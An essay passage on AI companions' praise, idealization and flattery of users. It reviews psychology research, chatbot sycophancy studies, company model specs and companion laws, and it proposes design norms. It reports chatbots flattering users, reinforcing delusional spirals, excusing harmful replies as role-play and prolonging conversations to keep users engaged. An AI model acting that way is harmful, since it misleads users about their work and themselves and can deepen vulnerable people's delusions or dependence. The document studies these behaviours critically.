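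Kawall's version of friendship is easier for an AI companion to imitate. The companion can read a story closely, find strengths that a hurried reader would miss, mention the faults and encourage the author to continue. None of this requires an opinion more favourable than the evidence supports.

### Beliefs that lead to action

Bortolotti judges an optimistic belief by whether it keeps people working towards their goals, which doesn't depend on who encouraged the belief. One of her examples is a study of men at risk of AIDS. Those who knew they carried HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than those who knew they didn't carry it, and such optimism was associated with healthier behaviour. The men's beliefs were often more than slightly unrealistic, but gave them a reason to look after themselves.

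If Bortolotti is right, a companion that expresses confidence in its user could help her even if it has none. But the HIV study was correlational, and the men's optimism was their own rather than something a machine had told them. Bortolotti also warns against beliefs that make people feel invulnerable. A companion that tells a user "any publisher would be lucky to have you" may leave her unprepared for a rejection, whereas "you could get this published if you fix the ending" gives her something to work on.

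### What makes praise flattery

Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, argue that flattery differs from an honest compliment mainly in its motive, a wish to win the hearer's favour. When introducing a woman, listing her degrees and awards is appropriate at a public lecture but can be flattery at a private dinner.

In their comparison, flattery is to compliments what lying is to assertions. The hearer learns something from an honest compliment because the speaker wouldn't have given it without believing it. A flatterer would have given it anyway if it was useful, so even a true compliment from a flatterer who knows the subject well gives the hearer no knowledge. Such praise shouldn't change the user's mind about her story, just as passages picked only because they are good shouldn't.

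Hillary can therefore exaggerate without flattering Bill. Eylon and Heyd make a similar point about courtship, where lovers say extravagant things but in some sense believe them, and want love rather than an advantage.

Eylon and Heyd describe two extremes of flatterer. The manipulative flatterer coolly pursues a benefit, such as a promotion. The obsequious flatterer craves attention and friendship, and is partly sincere, but doesn't fully understand his own motives. Both offer a false version of something people are right to want. Eylon and Heyd follow Plato in comparing flattery to pastry cooking that passes for medicine, because it gives pleasure while appearing to do good.

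People are vulnerable to flattery partly because they are right to value honest opinions. Someone who trusts no praise is safe from flatterers but can't benefit from a sincere compliment. A user who ignores everything nice her companion says would likewise get no benefit from any praise that was accurate.

### Whether a companion can flatter, lie or idealize

There is a good argument that an AI companion can't flatter, lie to or idealize its user. Flattery requires a wish to win favour, lying requires saying something one believes to be false, and idealizing someone requires having an opinion of them. Du and colleagues hold that AI systems have no intentions or conscious goals. Knox and colleagues use a definition of deception that requires "willful misrepresentation". If a model has no will, it can't deceive anyone in this sense, although the company that designed the companion can.

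But a companion's praise can have the same defect as a flatterer's. Eylon and Heyd note that flatterers who are unaware of their reasons are just as unreliable as those who know them. They identify two core elements in Plato's account of flattery, the effort to please and the disregard of truth. Training a model to give answers that users like can lead to something close to both, whether or not the model wants anything.

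One could test whether a companion has a settled view of a story by giving the story to the same model in many new conversations, without saying who wrote it, and asking for a mark out of ten. If the model nearly always gave it a 5 but the companion told the author it was superb, the praise would look much like a lie. If the marks instead ranged from 3 to 9 depending on the wording of the question, the praise would be unreliable because the companion had no settled view to report.

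The same test could show whether a companion idealizes its user. By Murray's measure, a companion idealizes the user if it rates her more highly than she rates herself, whatever happens inside the model. But Murray designed the measure for people, who usually have fairly stable opinions of their partners. If a companion's rating of the user's patience changes with her mood, she has no consistent image to grow into.

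Whether a companion can flatter therefore depends on why one is asking. Motives matter for deciding whom to blame, and the company is a better candidate for blame than the model. Motives matter less for protecting the user. Eylon and Heyd say that a knowingly false compliment with no ulterior motive may be tactful or polite rather than flattering. But if a charity with nothing to sell ran a companion that overpraised users' stories out of kindness, those users could be just as wrong about their writing as users who were overpraised for profit.

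### Praise that people know comes from a machine

Knowing that praise is automatic may not stop it from working. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew the compliments had nothing to do with how well they did. Even so, they felt better than people who got generic feedback, rated their own performance more highly and thought better of the computer. Their responses were similar to those of people who received sincere praise.

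The higher self-ratings are surprising, because praise that doesn't depend on performance isn't evidence that someone performed well. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seemed better at discounting flattery, but many of them earned money for good decisions. People may be able to ignore empty praise when they have a reason to, and enjoy it otherwise.

The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, too few to establish that flattery works as well as sincere praise. It also had no human flatterer. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from people by comparing their results with earlier research on human flattery. Shechtman and Horowitz challenged the broader idea that people treat computers like other people. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, they concluded from an experiment with structured text conversations that people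 behave differently with the two.

More recently, Cheng and colleagues told some participants in one of their experiments on imagined conflicts that a reply came from a person, and told others that it came from an AI. The effects of flattery persisted when the researchers controlled for the perceived source.

This suggests that endorsement can be persuasive without a human speaker. It is weak evidence about whether a companion's admiration can replace a spouse's, because the experiment compared the AI with a supposed human adviser who was not the participant's partner. That adviser lacked most of the features that could make a partner's praise special, such as having chosen the participant, shared a life with them or stayed through a conflict.

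### Characters that users write for themselves

Some users invent the character who admires them. Suppose the user with the short story instructs her companion to play Captain Laurent, a ship's officer who has adored her since they met in Lisbon. When Laurent says he thought of her all through the storm, he doesn't deceive her, because she knows there was no storm. He probably doesn't flatter her either, since she wrote his part, and Eylon and Heyd hold that people can't flatter themselves.

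But the fiction doesn't cover everything they discuss. If she shows Laurent her real story and he calls it a masterpiece, she may not know whether the praise is part of the game or an assessment. If she sent the story to an agent because of his praise, she would be making a real decision.

A user may also find it hard to keep the companion's character at a distance. Knox and colleagues list design for believability, which leads users to suspend their disbelief about a companion's emotions and desires, among the causes of harm. They quote a Replika user who knew that the companion was "a program" but wrote that "to me she's real". A companion can also stay in character for months, much longer than a theatre audience has to suspend its disbelief.

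We don't yet know whether praise can change how someone sees herself when she knows it is fictional. Fogg and Nass's results suggest that praise can still affect people who see through it, at least in how they rate a single performance. Eylon and Heyd add that people can enjoy flattery they see through because it shows that somebody considers them worth flattering. A user has less reason to feel that pleasure if she asked for the flattery herself.

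Research on self-affirmation, which Bortolotti discusses, is more promising. When people in poverty described past achievements they were proud of, they then made better decisions. They didn't need anyone else to admire them, but their achievements were real. Captain Laurent might help in a similar way by reminding the user that she drove her neighbour to the hospital at two in the morning. If he praises her courage in an imaginary storm, she may enjoy the evening but get no other benefit.

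## Which users gain from idealization and which are harmed

Most studies so far report average effects, which can hide opposite effects in different people. If lavish praise made confident writers bolder and insecure ones more cautious, a study that pooled them might find that praise has no effect. A single policy for all users may therefore be wrong for many of them.

### Low self-esteem

People tend to give more lavish praise to those with low self-esteem. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *That’s not Just Beautiful—That’s Incredibly Beautiful!*, asked 712 adults, mostly Dutch mothers, what they would say to six imaginary children who had drawn a picture, solved a maths problem or played the piano. They counted praise as inflated if it contained a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect". The adults inflated 33% of their praise for children described as unhappy with themselves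 and 18% of their praise for confident children. The researchers also filmed 114 parents giving their own children maths problems at home. Children with lower self-esteem again received more inflated praise, even after the researchers allowed for how many problems each child solved.

They then tested what such praise does. At a science museum, 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied a Van Gogh painting and received a note said to be from a professional painter. The note called the drawing "incredibly beautiful" or just "beautiful", or didn't comment on it. The children then chose what to draw next from four pairs of pictures, each with an easy picture and a hard one from which they would learn more.

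Compared with modest praise, inflated praise led children with high self-esteem to choose more hard pictures and children with low self-esteem to choose fewer. For a child one standard deviation below average in self-esteem, the study's estimated effect of hearing "incredibly beautiful" instead of "beautiful" was about 0.5 fewer hard pictures out of four. This reduction was statistically significant only for children at least 1.3 standard deviations below average, or about one child in ten if self-esteem follows a bell curve.

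Brummelman and colleagues think inflated praise sets a standard. A child told that her drawing is incredibly beautiful is expected to do as well again, and if she doubts her ability, she can avoid failing by choosing an easy picture. These children rated the inflated note as no less sincere than the modest one, which counts against self-verification theory's explanation that they didn't believe the praise.

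A later experiment also found that modest praise helps insecure children, but not that inflated praise harms them. In Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022), *Parental praise and children’s exploration*, 202 children tried to copy a line in virtual reality without seeing what they drew. Halfway through, a parent told them they had done well, told them they had done incredibly well, or gave no praise. After modest praise, children with low self-esteem varied their movements more when they failed, which is how people find a better technique. Inflated praise neither helped nor harmed them.

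Modest praise had the opposite effect on children with high self-esteem, who explored less after it. Perhaps "you did well" disappointed them.

These were children responding to a single remark, but some research on adults suggests a similar effect. Brummelman and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which very positive feedback, such as very high test scores, made people with low self-esteem afraid of failing later. Tomlinson's over-idealized participants were also afraid of being found out.

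In Murray's study of couples, even people with low self-esteem were happier when their partners admired them. This need not contradict the experiments with children, because Murray measured satisfaction, while those experiments measured what the children tried next. A user who thinks she is slow may be delighted to hear that her short story is one of the finest ever written, but the same praise may make her afraid to start another.

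In Lemay and Clark's research, insecure people may suspect that a partner is just being careful not to upset them, but Ashokkumar and Swann report that they can enjoy a compliment about a specific act. For these users, "the scene in the kitchen works well" is probably better than "you're a brilliant writer", because it is easier to believe and doesn't set a standard for everything they write afterwards.

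### Grandiosity

Praise may carry a different risk for users who already think they are exceptional. For *Origins of narcissism in children* (2015), Brummelman and another group of colleagues surveyed 565 Dutch children, aged 7 to 11 at the start, and their parents four times over a year and a half. They distinguished parental warmth (expressing affection and appreciation) from overvaluation (believing that one's child is more special and more entitled than other children). According to Ohio State University's *How parents may help create their own little narcissists*, they measured overvaluation with a parent questionnaire that included the item "My child is a great example for other children to follow."

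Parents' overvaluation of a child predicted increases in narcissism but did not predict self-esteem, while their warmth predicted high self-esteem, according to *The Apple of Daddy's Eye*, a review of this research. The review adds that overvaluation and warmth are unrelated, so many affectionate parents don't think their child is superior.

If the results for parents carry over to companions, a designer worried about making users narcissistic can keep the companion's affection and remove its claims that the user is superior. A designer could easily make the companion colder instead, by treating affection and exaggerated praise as different amounts of the same thing. Steady liking resembles parental warmth, while telling a user "You see things that ordinary people can't" resembles overvaluation. So does "someone like you shouldn't have to apologize to her sister", which also implies that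 the user is entitled to special treatment.

Overvaluation also differs from partner idealization as Murray measured it, because people can idealize a partner without thinking that the partner is better or more deserving than others. This may be one reason idealization looks fairly harmless in couples.

Parents who overvalue their children also tend to make their approval conditional. They endorse statements such as "I would find it disappointing if my child was just a 'regular' child" (*Early physiological indicators of narcissism and self‐esteem in children*). A companion that constantly tells a user she is extraordinary may likewise make her wonder how it would treat her if she were ordinary.

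Some of these children may have inherited their narcissism rather than developed it from being overvalued, since overvaluing parents are often narcissistic themselves and narcissism is partly heritable. Adults' personalities may also be harder to change than children's, and nobody has shown that a companion can influence a user as a parent influences a child. *Narcissistic traits in young people* found that young people who remembered being overvalued had more grandiose traits, though less so if they also remembered a caring father. But people with grandiose traits may be more likely to remember being adored. The closest evidence about AI is Rathje's finding that validating chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves above average. Like overvaluation, that rating compares a person with others.

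### Mania and delusion

Idealization may do the most serious harm to people who are losing touch with reality. Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot.

Suppose a user writes that her equations may have overturned modern physics, and a model trained to please replies that this could be historic. She becomes more confident and writes back in stronger terms. The model bases its next answer on both her message and its own earlier reply, so that answer is likely to be even more enthusiastic. Even small increases can add up, because the loop can repeat hundreds of times.

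Dohnány and colleagues think this could happen to anyone but is more dangerous for some people. Those with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated, so they have fewer friends to question a new idea. Two of the researchers report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics. The team also ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Each copy's paranoia increased the other's, though a model playing a paranoid person may not react as a real person would.

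*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusion. About half involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved AI sentience. When the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

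The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In 3.6% of messages, the chatbot said that other people admired the user or soon would. The paper puts overall sycophancy at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. But that category includes summarizing what the user has just said, which good listeners also do, so the 37.5% is a better measure of flattery. Conversations tended to continue longer after messages that ascribed grand significance, and more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest.

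These figures describe conversations that went badly wrong and don't measure how often that happens. The researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group, so we don't know how often the same chatbots told other users that their ideas were historic. A language model did most of the labelling, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

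It is also possible that the users were becoming ill anyway and the chatbots merely echoed them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this on nearly the same set of messages. They modelled how far each delusional message raised the chance of later ones, and how quickly its influence faded:

influence after *t* turns = initial strength × ½^(*t* ÷ half-life)

| Direction of influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns |
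|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

Strength is measured in log-odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. A model in which chatbots influenced users fit the messages much better than one in which chatbots only echoed users.

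The chatbot's consistency with itself seems more important than how long its influence on the user lasts. Once the chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it, so a user whose own conviction was fading would keep encountering the idea. Mehta and colleagues emphasize that the chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer than the user's influence on the chatbot, but it becomes the stronger of the two only after about two turns, when little of either is left.

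The analysis can't establish cause, because something outside the conversation, such as several nights without sleep, could affect what a user writes for hours. Randomly assigning vulnerable people to a chatbot that encourages delusions would be unethical, so better evidence may be hard to get.

Newer models do better, though by less than it first appears. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from 18 such users' conversations and had newer models write the chatbot's replies. GPT-5.4's replies were sycophantic about 21% of the time, compared with 35.5% for GPT-4o when it was run again on the same excerpts. The original replies were sycophantic 62.2% of the time, but that figure exaggerates the improvement because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. The rate of delusional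 replies, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, fell from 50.3% for the rerun GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

Long conversations remain a problem. Giving a model 100 more of the earlier messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the rate of replies affirming a bond with the user by about six. Sycophancy showed no clear change. A year of nightly conversations with a companion produces a much longer history than 100 messages.

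### Adolescents and isolated adults

Adolescents might be especially sensitive to a companion's opinion because they are still working out what they are like. But Brummelman's experiments only included children up to age 12, and according to the 2022 paper, adolescents are more likely than younger children to reject adults' evaluations. A teenager who ignores her mother's compliments may take the same words more seriously from a companion that talks like a boyfriend.

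There is little direct evidence on which users gain from idealization and which are harmed. Moore and colleagues' study of chat logs cites surveys in which 13% of American teenagers used generative AI for emotional support and 52% regularly used AI for companionship. The second figure is much higher than Pew's estimates, probably because it uses a broader definition. Neither survey shows how admiration affects teenagers.

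The best-known cases involve teenagers who died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died in 2024 after months of romantic conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and his family sued the company. Adam Raine, 16, had confided in ChatGPT before his death. Character.AI later announced that it would stop offering open-ended role-play to users under 18. These deaths are a good reason for caution with young users, but we can't tell from them whether the decisive factor was praise, romance, poor handling of a crisis or something unrelated to the chatbot.

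An isolated adult has fewer people to correct a companion's mistakes. If the companion overpraises a woman's short story and she has no friend to read it and tell her that the middle drags, she may hear no other opinion until an agent rejects the story.

Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, mainly because of the most isolated participants. In Zhang's survey of Character.AI users, by contrast, the link between use and lower well-being was no stronger among people with few friends. This evidence doesn't show whether isolation makes companions harmful or leads unhappy people to use them more. Isolated people may also have the most to gain, since they might otherwise spend the evening alone. The loneliness trials suggest that companions provide short-term relief, but they didn't test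 whether isolated people need to be admired to get it.

### The amplifier hypothesis

For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic or similarly intimate relationships with AI. They concluded that companions help some people and harm others because a companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it. People who arrive wanting to heal or grow benefit, while avoidant or self-centred people become more avoidant or self-centred.

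One woman first modelled her companion on a violent former partner. She gradually reshaped it into a "guiding partner", and said she became calmer with complaints at work and much more confident. Another said she had become selfish and got upset whenever friends disagreed with her. Her therapist had first suggested talking to an AI but later warned her against relying on it. She couldn't accept that advice because she felt the companion "must be on my side".

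Pang and colleagues think two other things affect the outcome. Some users noticed they were seeing less of their friends and cut back on using the companion. Others belonged to online communities where more experienced users helped those who had become too absorbed.

The interviews are detailed, lasting up to three hours each, but they can't establish the hypothesis. Participants came mainly from one Chinese social media platform, and most were young women. All had to be in a current relationship with an AI, so the study missed people who had left because the relationship harmed them or because they had recovered and no longer needed it. The researchers belong to the community they studied. This helped participants speak freely, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have made their interpretations more favourable.

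More seriously, nobody measured the participants' emotional states when they started. The woman with the violent former partner was heartbroken and had contemplated suicide. If companions simply amplified emotional states, she should have got worse. Pang and colleagues can answer that she arrived with an intention to heal, but they inferred such intentions from interviews held after they knew the outcomes, so their theory could be made to fit almost any result.

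A better test would measure people's state first, randomly give some of them a companion, and fit an equation like this:

later state = a + b × starting state + c × companion + d × (starting state × companion) + error

Here "companion" is 1 for people who got one and 0 for the others. If companions amplify the gap between people who start well and people who start badly, d should be positive. If they help the people who start worst the most, it should be negative.

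Brummelman's drawing experiment had a similar design but tested praise instead of a companion. Inflated praise widened the gap between confident and insecure children in how many hard pictures they chose, and modest praise reversed it. If companions work similarly, inflated ratings, rather than companions themselves, may widen the gap between confident and insecure users, and a companion that praised people modestly might not widen it at all. The virtual-reality experiment supports only the part about modest praise, because inflated praise had no clear effect there.

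### Telling users apart

A companion has to know which group a user belongs to before it can give her what suits that group. Brummelman's researchers gave children a questionnaire, but a companion usually has only the conversation. If a user writes at four in the morning that her story is a masterpiece, she may be pleased to have finished it, habitually boastful, becoming manic, or joking.

Automated detection of delusional or violent messages is still unreliable. In the study by Mehta and colleagues, about a third of the user messages that a language model labelled delusional were not delusional according to most human raters, and the model missed a fifth of the messages that most raters did consider delusional. The raters agreed with each other only moderately. Two of Moore's colleagues read all 133 messages that a model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

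Users whom idealization could harm are harder to identify when their condition is rare. Suppose 50 of a company's 10,000 users are becoming manic, and its detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 40 manic users and about 498 others, so only about 7% of the people it flags will be manic. If the companion responded warily to everyone flagged, it would let down many users who were just happy.

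A model can also make the opposite error and mistake a delusion for fiction. In *DelusionEval*, one model often justified harmful replies in its written reasoning by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. That reading would be correct for a user who invented a ship's captain to adore her, but dangerous for one who has come to believe the captain is alive.

Guessing how much praise a user needs from their background is risky too. *You did incredibly well!* reports from experiments that teachers' inflated praise could make children from poorer families seem more hardworking but less clever. A companion that praised some users more because it assumed they were poor or badly educated could insult them in the same way.

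An AI companion could correctly guess that a user is insecure and still respond badly. The parents in Brummelman's study gave more inflated praise to children with lower self-esteem. They had probably noticed which children were insecure, but they responded with the kind of praise that the drawing experiment suggests can backfire. A language model trained on human writing and ratings could easily pick up the same habit.

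## Design norms for a companion's praise and affection

A companion may misjudge what a user needs, so designers need rules about its praise. Some AI companies have published such rules. Governments have begun to regulate companions, but mostly to prevent other harms.

### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganized it around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. If a user is quarreling with their sister, that would seem to include the sister as well as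 the user.

The previous version of OpenAI's Model Spec had detailed rules on flattery. OpenAI (2025) told its models to respond to people's work as a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise", and not to tell white lies. For example, if someone who cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, the model should not say it is sure she will.

One example in that version is a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. The approved reply praises the poem warmly, suggests adding a sensory detail and notes that it doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The rejected reply is just as warm but doesn't mention the pattern. OpenAI evidently allowed generous praise as long as the user also got the relevant facts. Vennemeyer's measure of excess praise might flag both replies, since the poem is slight.

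The rules on affection were stricter. Models could not form any relationship that undermined a user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and they could not start flirting or become unduly familiar. If a user said she was lonely, the model could offer to talk, but it could not tell her that she was special to it or that talking to her made it happy.

OpenAI also made its rules on affection harder to override than its rule against sycophancy. The sycophancy rule was a "user-level" principle, which users and app developers can set aside with an explicit instruction. The rule about human relationships was at the "root" level, which only OpenAI can change. A user could therefore ask for a companion that admired her, but not for one that turned her against her friends.

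Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the older rules are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. But Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had cut references to kindness and a section on loving humanity under the heading of style. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences.

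In *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic asks its model Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest. Anthropic also treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone as a breach of honesty. It acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to these ideals.

Anthropic found that in conversations about personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic 9% of the time when the user didn't push back and 18% of the time when the user did. The company thinks this happens because Claude is trained to be empathetic and gets only the user's side. It therefore wrote practice scenarios in which users criticize Claude's first assessment or give a lot of one-sided detail, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against Claude's constitution. If both copies fail to recognize the same kinds of sycophancy, this training may not remove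 them.

*SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o also became excessively sycophantic in April 2025, even though the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI has since begun to test for dependence too, using a benchmark for emotional reliance included in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). According to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of users, which is still a very large number of people, send messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

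Companies that offer dedicated companions have attracted attention mainly for their rules on sex and age. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended role-play to minors. Knox and colleagues note that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Neither rule limits how much a companion may praise its user.

### What the laws require

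California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. Companies must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must try to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Legislators removed a provision from the bill that would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged.

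New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They must also remind users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours during long conversations.

China's internet regulator proposed broader rules in December 2025, though the final version may differ. The draft would bar companies from making emotional dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and from setting emotional traps that lead users to make unreasonable decisions. Companies would also have to give users an easy way to leave.

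| | Praise | Dependence | Disclosure | Self-harm | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Only break reminders for minors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York | No | No | Yes | Yes | No separate rules |
| China (2025 draft) | Only if manipulative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New York's companion law allows a companion to tell every adult user that their short story is a masterpiece, as long as it reminds them that it is an AI. The reminder would do little to correct the praise. Fogg and Nass found that compliments can work even on people who know the compliments are automatic.

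### Four views of what a companion should do

Research on couples and therapy suggests four views of how a companion should treat its user. Murray favours idealization, Swann favours self-verification, Neff and Karney favour high overall regard with an accurate view of specific traits, and Rogers favours acceptance without evaluation. These theories are about people, so the table extrapolates from them to AI companions.

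| | Murray | Swann | Neff and Karney | Rogers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady liking | Yes | Yes, if she also feels known | Yes | Yes, above all |
| Charitable interpretation | Yes, generously | Only if she would recognize herself in it | Yes, if the companion still sees the fault | Try to understand her rather than excuse her |
| Confidence in potential | Yes, even beyond what she believes | Yes, starting from her own view of herself | Yes, with an honest account of the present | Yes, but the goal must be hers |
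| Inflated ratings | Mild ones | Not if they contradict her self-view | No | No, and few ratings of any kind |
| Endorsement | The theory doesn't require it | Only where it fits her self-view | Only when she is right | Accept her feelings without ruling on the act |

### Steady liking and goodbyes

All four views support steady liking for the user, so a designer can include it without deciding which view is right. This liking should not depend on whether the user succeeds, agrees with the companion or keeps using the app.

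The evidence that idealizing users helps them is modest, since trials of caring chatbots found short-term relief from loneliness but no clear benefit over several weeks. There is also little evidence that it harms them.

It may not be honest for a companion to say "I like talking with you", because nobody knows whether a companion likes anything. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told models not to make confident claims about their own subjective experience. To convey acceptance without claiming a feeling, a cautious designer could choose words that describe what the companion will do, such as "you can tell me about it however it went".

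How a companion responds to a goodbye shows whether its affection depends on the user staying. When a user says goodnight, the companion should say goodnight back, without mentioning something exciting it was about to tell her or saying it will be lonely. A company can check this by measuring how often its companion tries to prolong a conversation after the user says goodbye.

Leaving for good is harder, because some users worry about what will happen to the companion. Knox and colleagues suggest that giving the companion a happy ending might make leaving easier. They cite the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Many children were distressed when their Tamagotchi died of neglect, but some Tamagotchis that were well cared for grew up, found a partner and moved away.

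The user should decide when the relationship with a companion ends. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play from its companions. Pang and colleagues recount that users described grief comparable to losing a human partner, and that moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide hotlines. A companion that suddenly announced it had met someone and was moving away could cause similar grief, however cheerful the story.

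### Charitable interpretation and serious problems

The views differ more on how charitable a companion should be about a user's faults. McNulty's findings on newlyweds are a reason not to be too charitable when problems are severe.

A reasonable rule is for a companion to interpret the user's motives charitably and describe their actions plainly. It can say, "I think you were frightened, and you were unkind to her." This fits Neff and Karney's view, and Rogers could accept much of it, though he would probably rather help the user recognize for herself that she was unkind.

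The companion should also become less charitable as the possible harm grows. Wrongly assuming that a user forgot a birthday because she was busy does little harm. But if the companion wrongly assumes that she drove home drunk because she'd had a hard week, someone could die the next time. It should also be less charitable when behavior repeats. A companion that saves notes can notice that this is the user's fourth quarrel in a month, and mention it.

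In an extreme example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow. A companion that charitably interpreted this as inspiration might find her a cheap ticket, which is roughly the reply OpenAI rejected. The approved reply acknowledges her energy but suggests that she rest and talk to someone she trusts. This rule works only if the companion detects the danger, which models still do unreliably.

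A companion that has been too generous will find it difficult to correct course, since its earlier replies influence its later ones. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a test in which newer models took over conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. A company could run the same test on a companion by having it continue a conversation in which the user's temper had been excused for a month.

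### Confidence and whose ideal it serves

The Michelangelo research provides the best support for expressing confidence in what a user could become, but it applies mainly when the ideal is her own. Before a companion encourages a user to become a published novelist, it should find out whether she wants to be one, since she may write just because she enjoys it.

All four views are compatible with this rule, and so is OpenAI's stated aim of helping people pursue what matters to them. The rule is hard to apply when the companion has influenced the ideal. If it has told a user for six months that she was born to write, it is partly responsible for her ambition, and supporting her goal may just mean supporting its own suggestion. The companion could look for signs that she had the goal before it encouraged her, such as a writing class she took years ago. It could also tell her that publishing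 was its idea.

A companion that expresses confidence in a writer should also suggest a next step, such as fixing her story's ending. Murray's view would allow more optimism than the evidence supports, and Bortolotti's work suggests that such optimism can help if it keeps people trying. The companion can be a little too hopeful about the writer's next year while still describing her current story accurately.

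### Ratings and the evidence for them

Only Murray's view favours inflated ratings, and the couples in Murray's research admired each other only mildly, so even on this view there is no evidence for telling everyone that their work is superb. Swann's view allows high ratings for users who already think highly of themselves, but they may need them least.

A companion should praise specific things the user did. If it tells a writer, "The scene in the kitchen works because neither of them mentions the letter," she can check that against the page and learn what to do again. Insecure users also seem to find such praise easier to accept.

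A companion should cite evidence for its praise, but its overall assessment also has to depend on the quality of the work, because it can find a good sentence in almost any story. A company could test this by having experienced editors rank 50 stories, then giving the companion each story as if its user had written it. If the companion praises the worst ten almost as much as the best ten, its praise is uninformative about quality, even if every compliment is accurate.

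A companion doesn't have to rate everything its user shares. Rogers would warn that a user who is graded on every paragraph may stop sharing the ones she is unsure of. If she just wants to share a story, the companion can talk about the characters. But under OpenAI's 2025 rules, deliberately withholding information is a lie if that information would materially change what the user believes. By that standard, if the story's ending is weak and she says she is sending it to an agent, the companion should tell her about the ending even if she doesn't ask.

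Murray's view may hold better for traits such as kindness than for abilities, since Tomlinson's results suggest that idealizing such traits is less likely to backfire. A companion that sees a user as slightly kinder than she is will probably do little harm, unless she relies on its opinion to decide whether she owes someone an apology.

### Endorsement and people outside the conversation

None of the four views requires a companion to tell a user she was right when she was wrong. The evidence against doing so, mainly from Cheng's experiments, is stronger than the evidence on any of the other four kinds of treatment.

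A companion can accept a user's feelings without accepting her account of someone else. If she describes a quarrel with her sister, it can say "that sounds painful" on her word alone, but "she has always been jealous of you" is a claim about a person it has never met. It could instead ask what her sister would say about the quarrel.

Always presenting both sides would be a mistake too. If a user says that her husband hits her, a companion that asks her to consider his perspective could help keep her in danger. The companion should not pretend to be unsure whether violence is acceptable, even though it has heard only one side. In ordinary quarrels, it should admit that it doesn't know what happened and avoid recommending anything drastic, such as cutting off a relative, based on one account.

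Claude was sycophantic twice as often after users pushed back, so companions should have a separate rule for pushback. A companion should change its assessment when the user supplies a new fact, such as that her sister had read her diary, but not when she only repeats the old facts more angrily.

### Settings for warmth

Users differ in how much affection they want, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them. ChatGPT already lets people adjust its personality. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company can train and test warmth and sycophancy independently, though the research on this is mixed.

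A warmth setting should change how a companion talks without changing what it concludes. The user might choose endearments, jokes, frequent encouragement or none of these. To test this, a company could submit the same story at every level of warmth and ask for a mark out of ten. If the story gets a 5 at the coldest level and an 8 at the warmest, the setting is also changing how honest the companion is, and the user won't know it.

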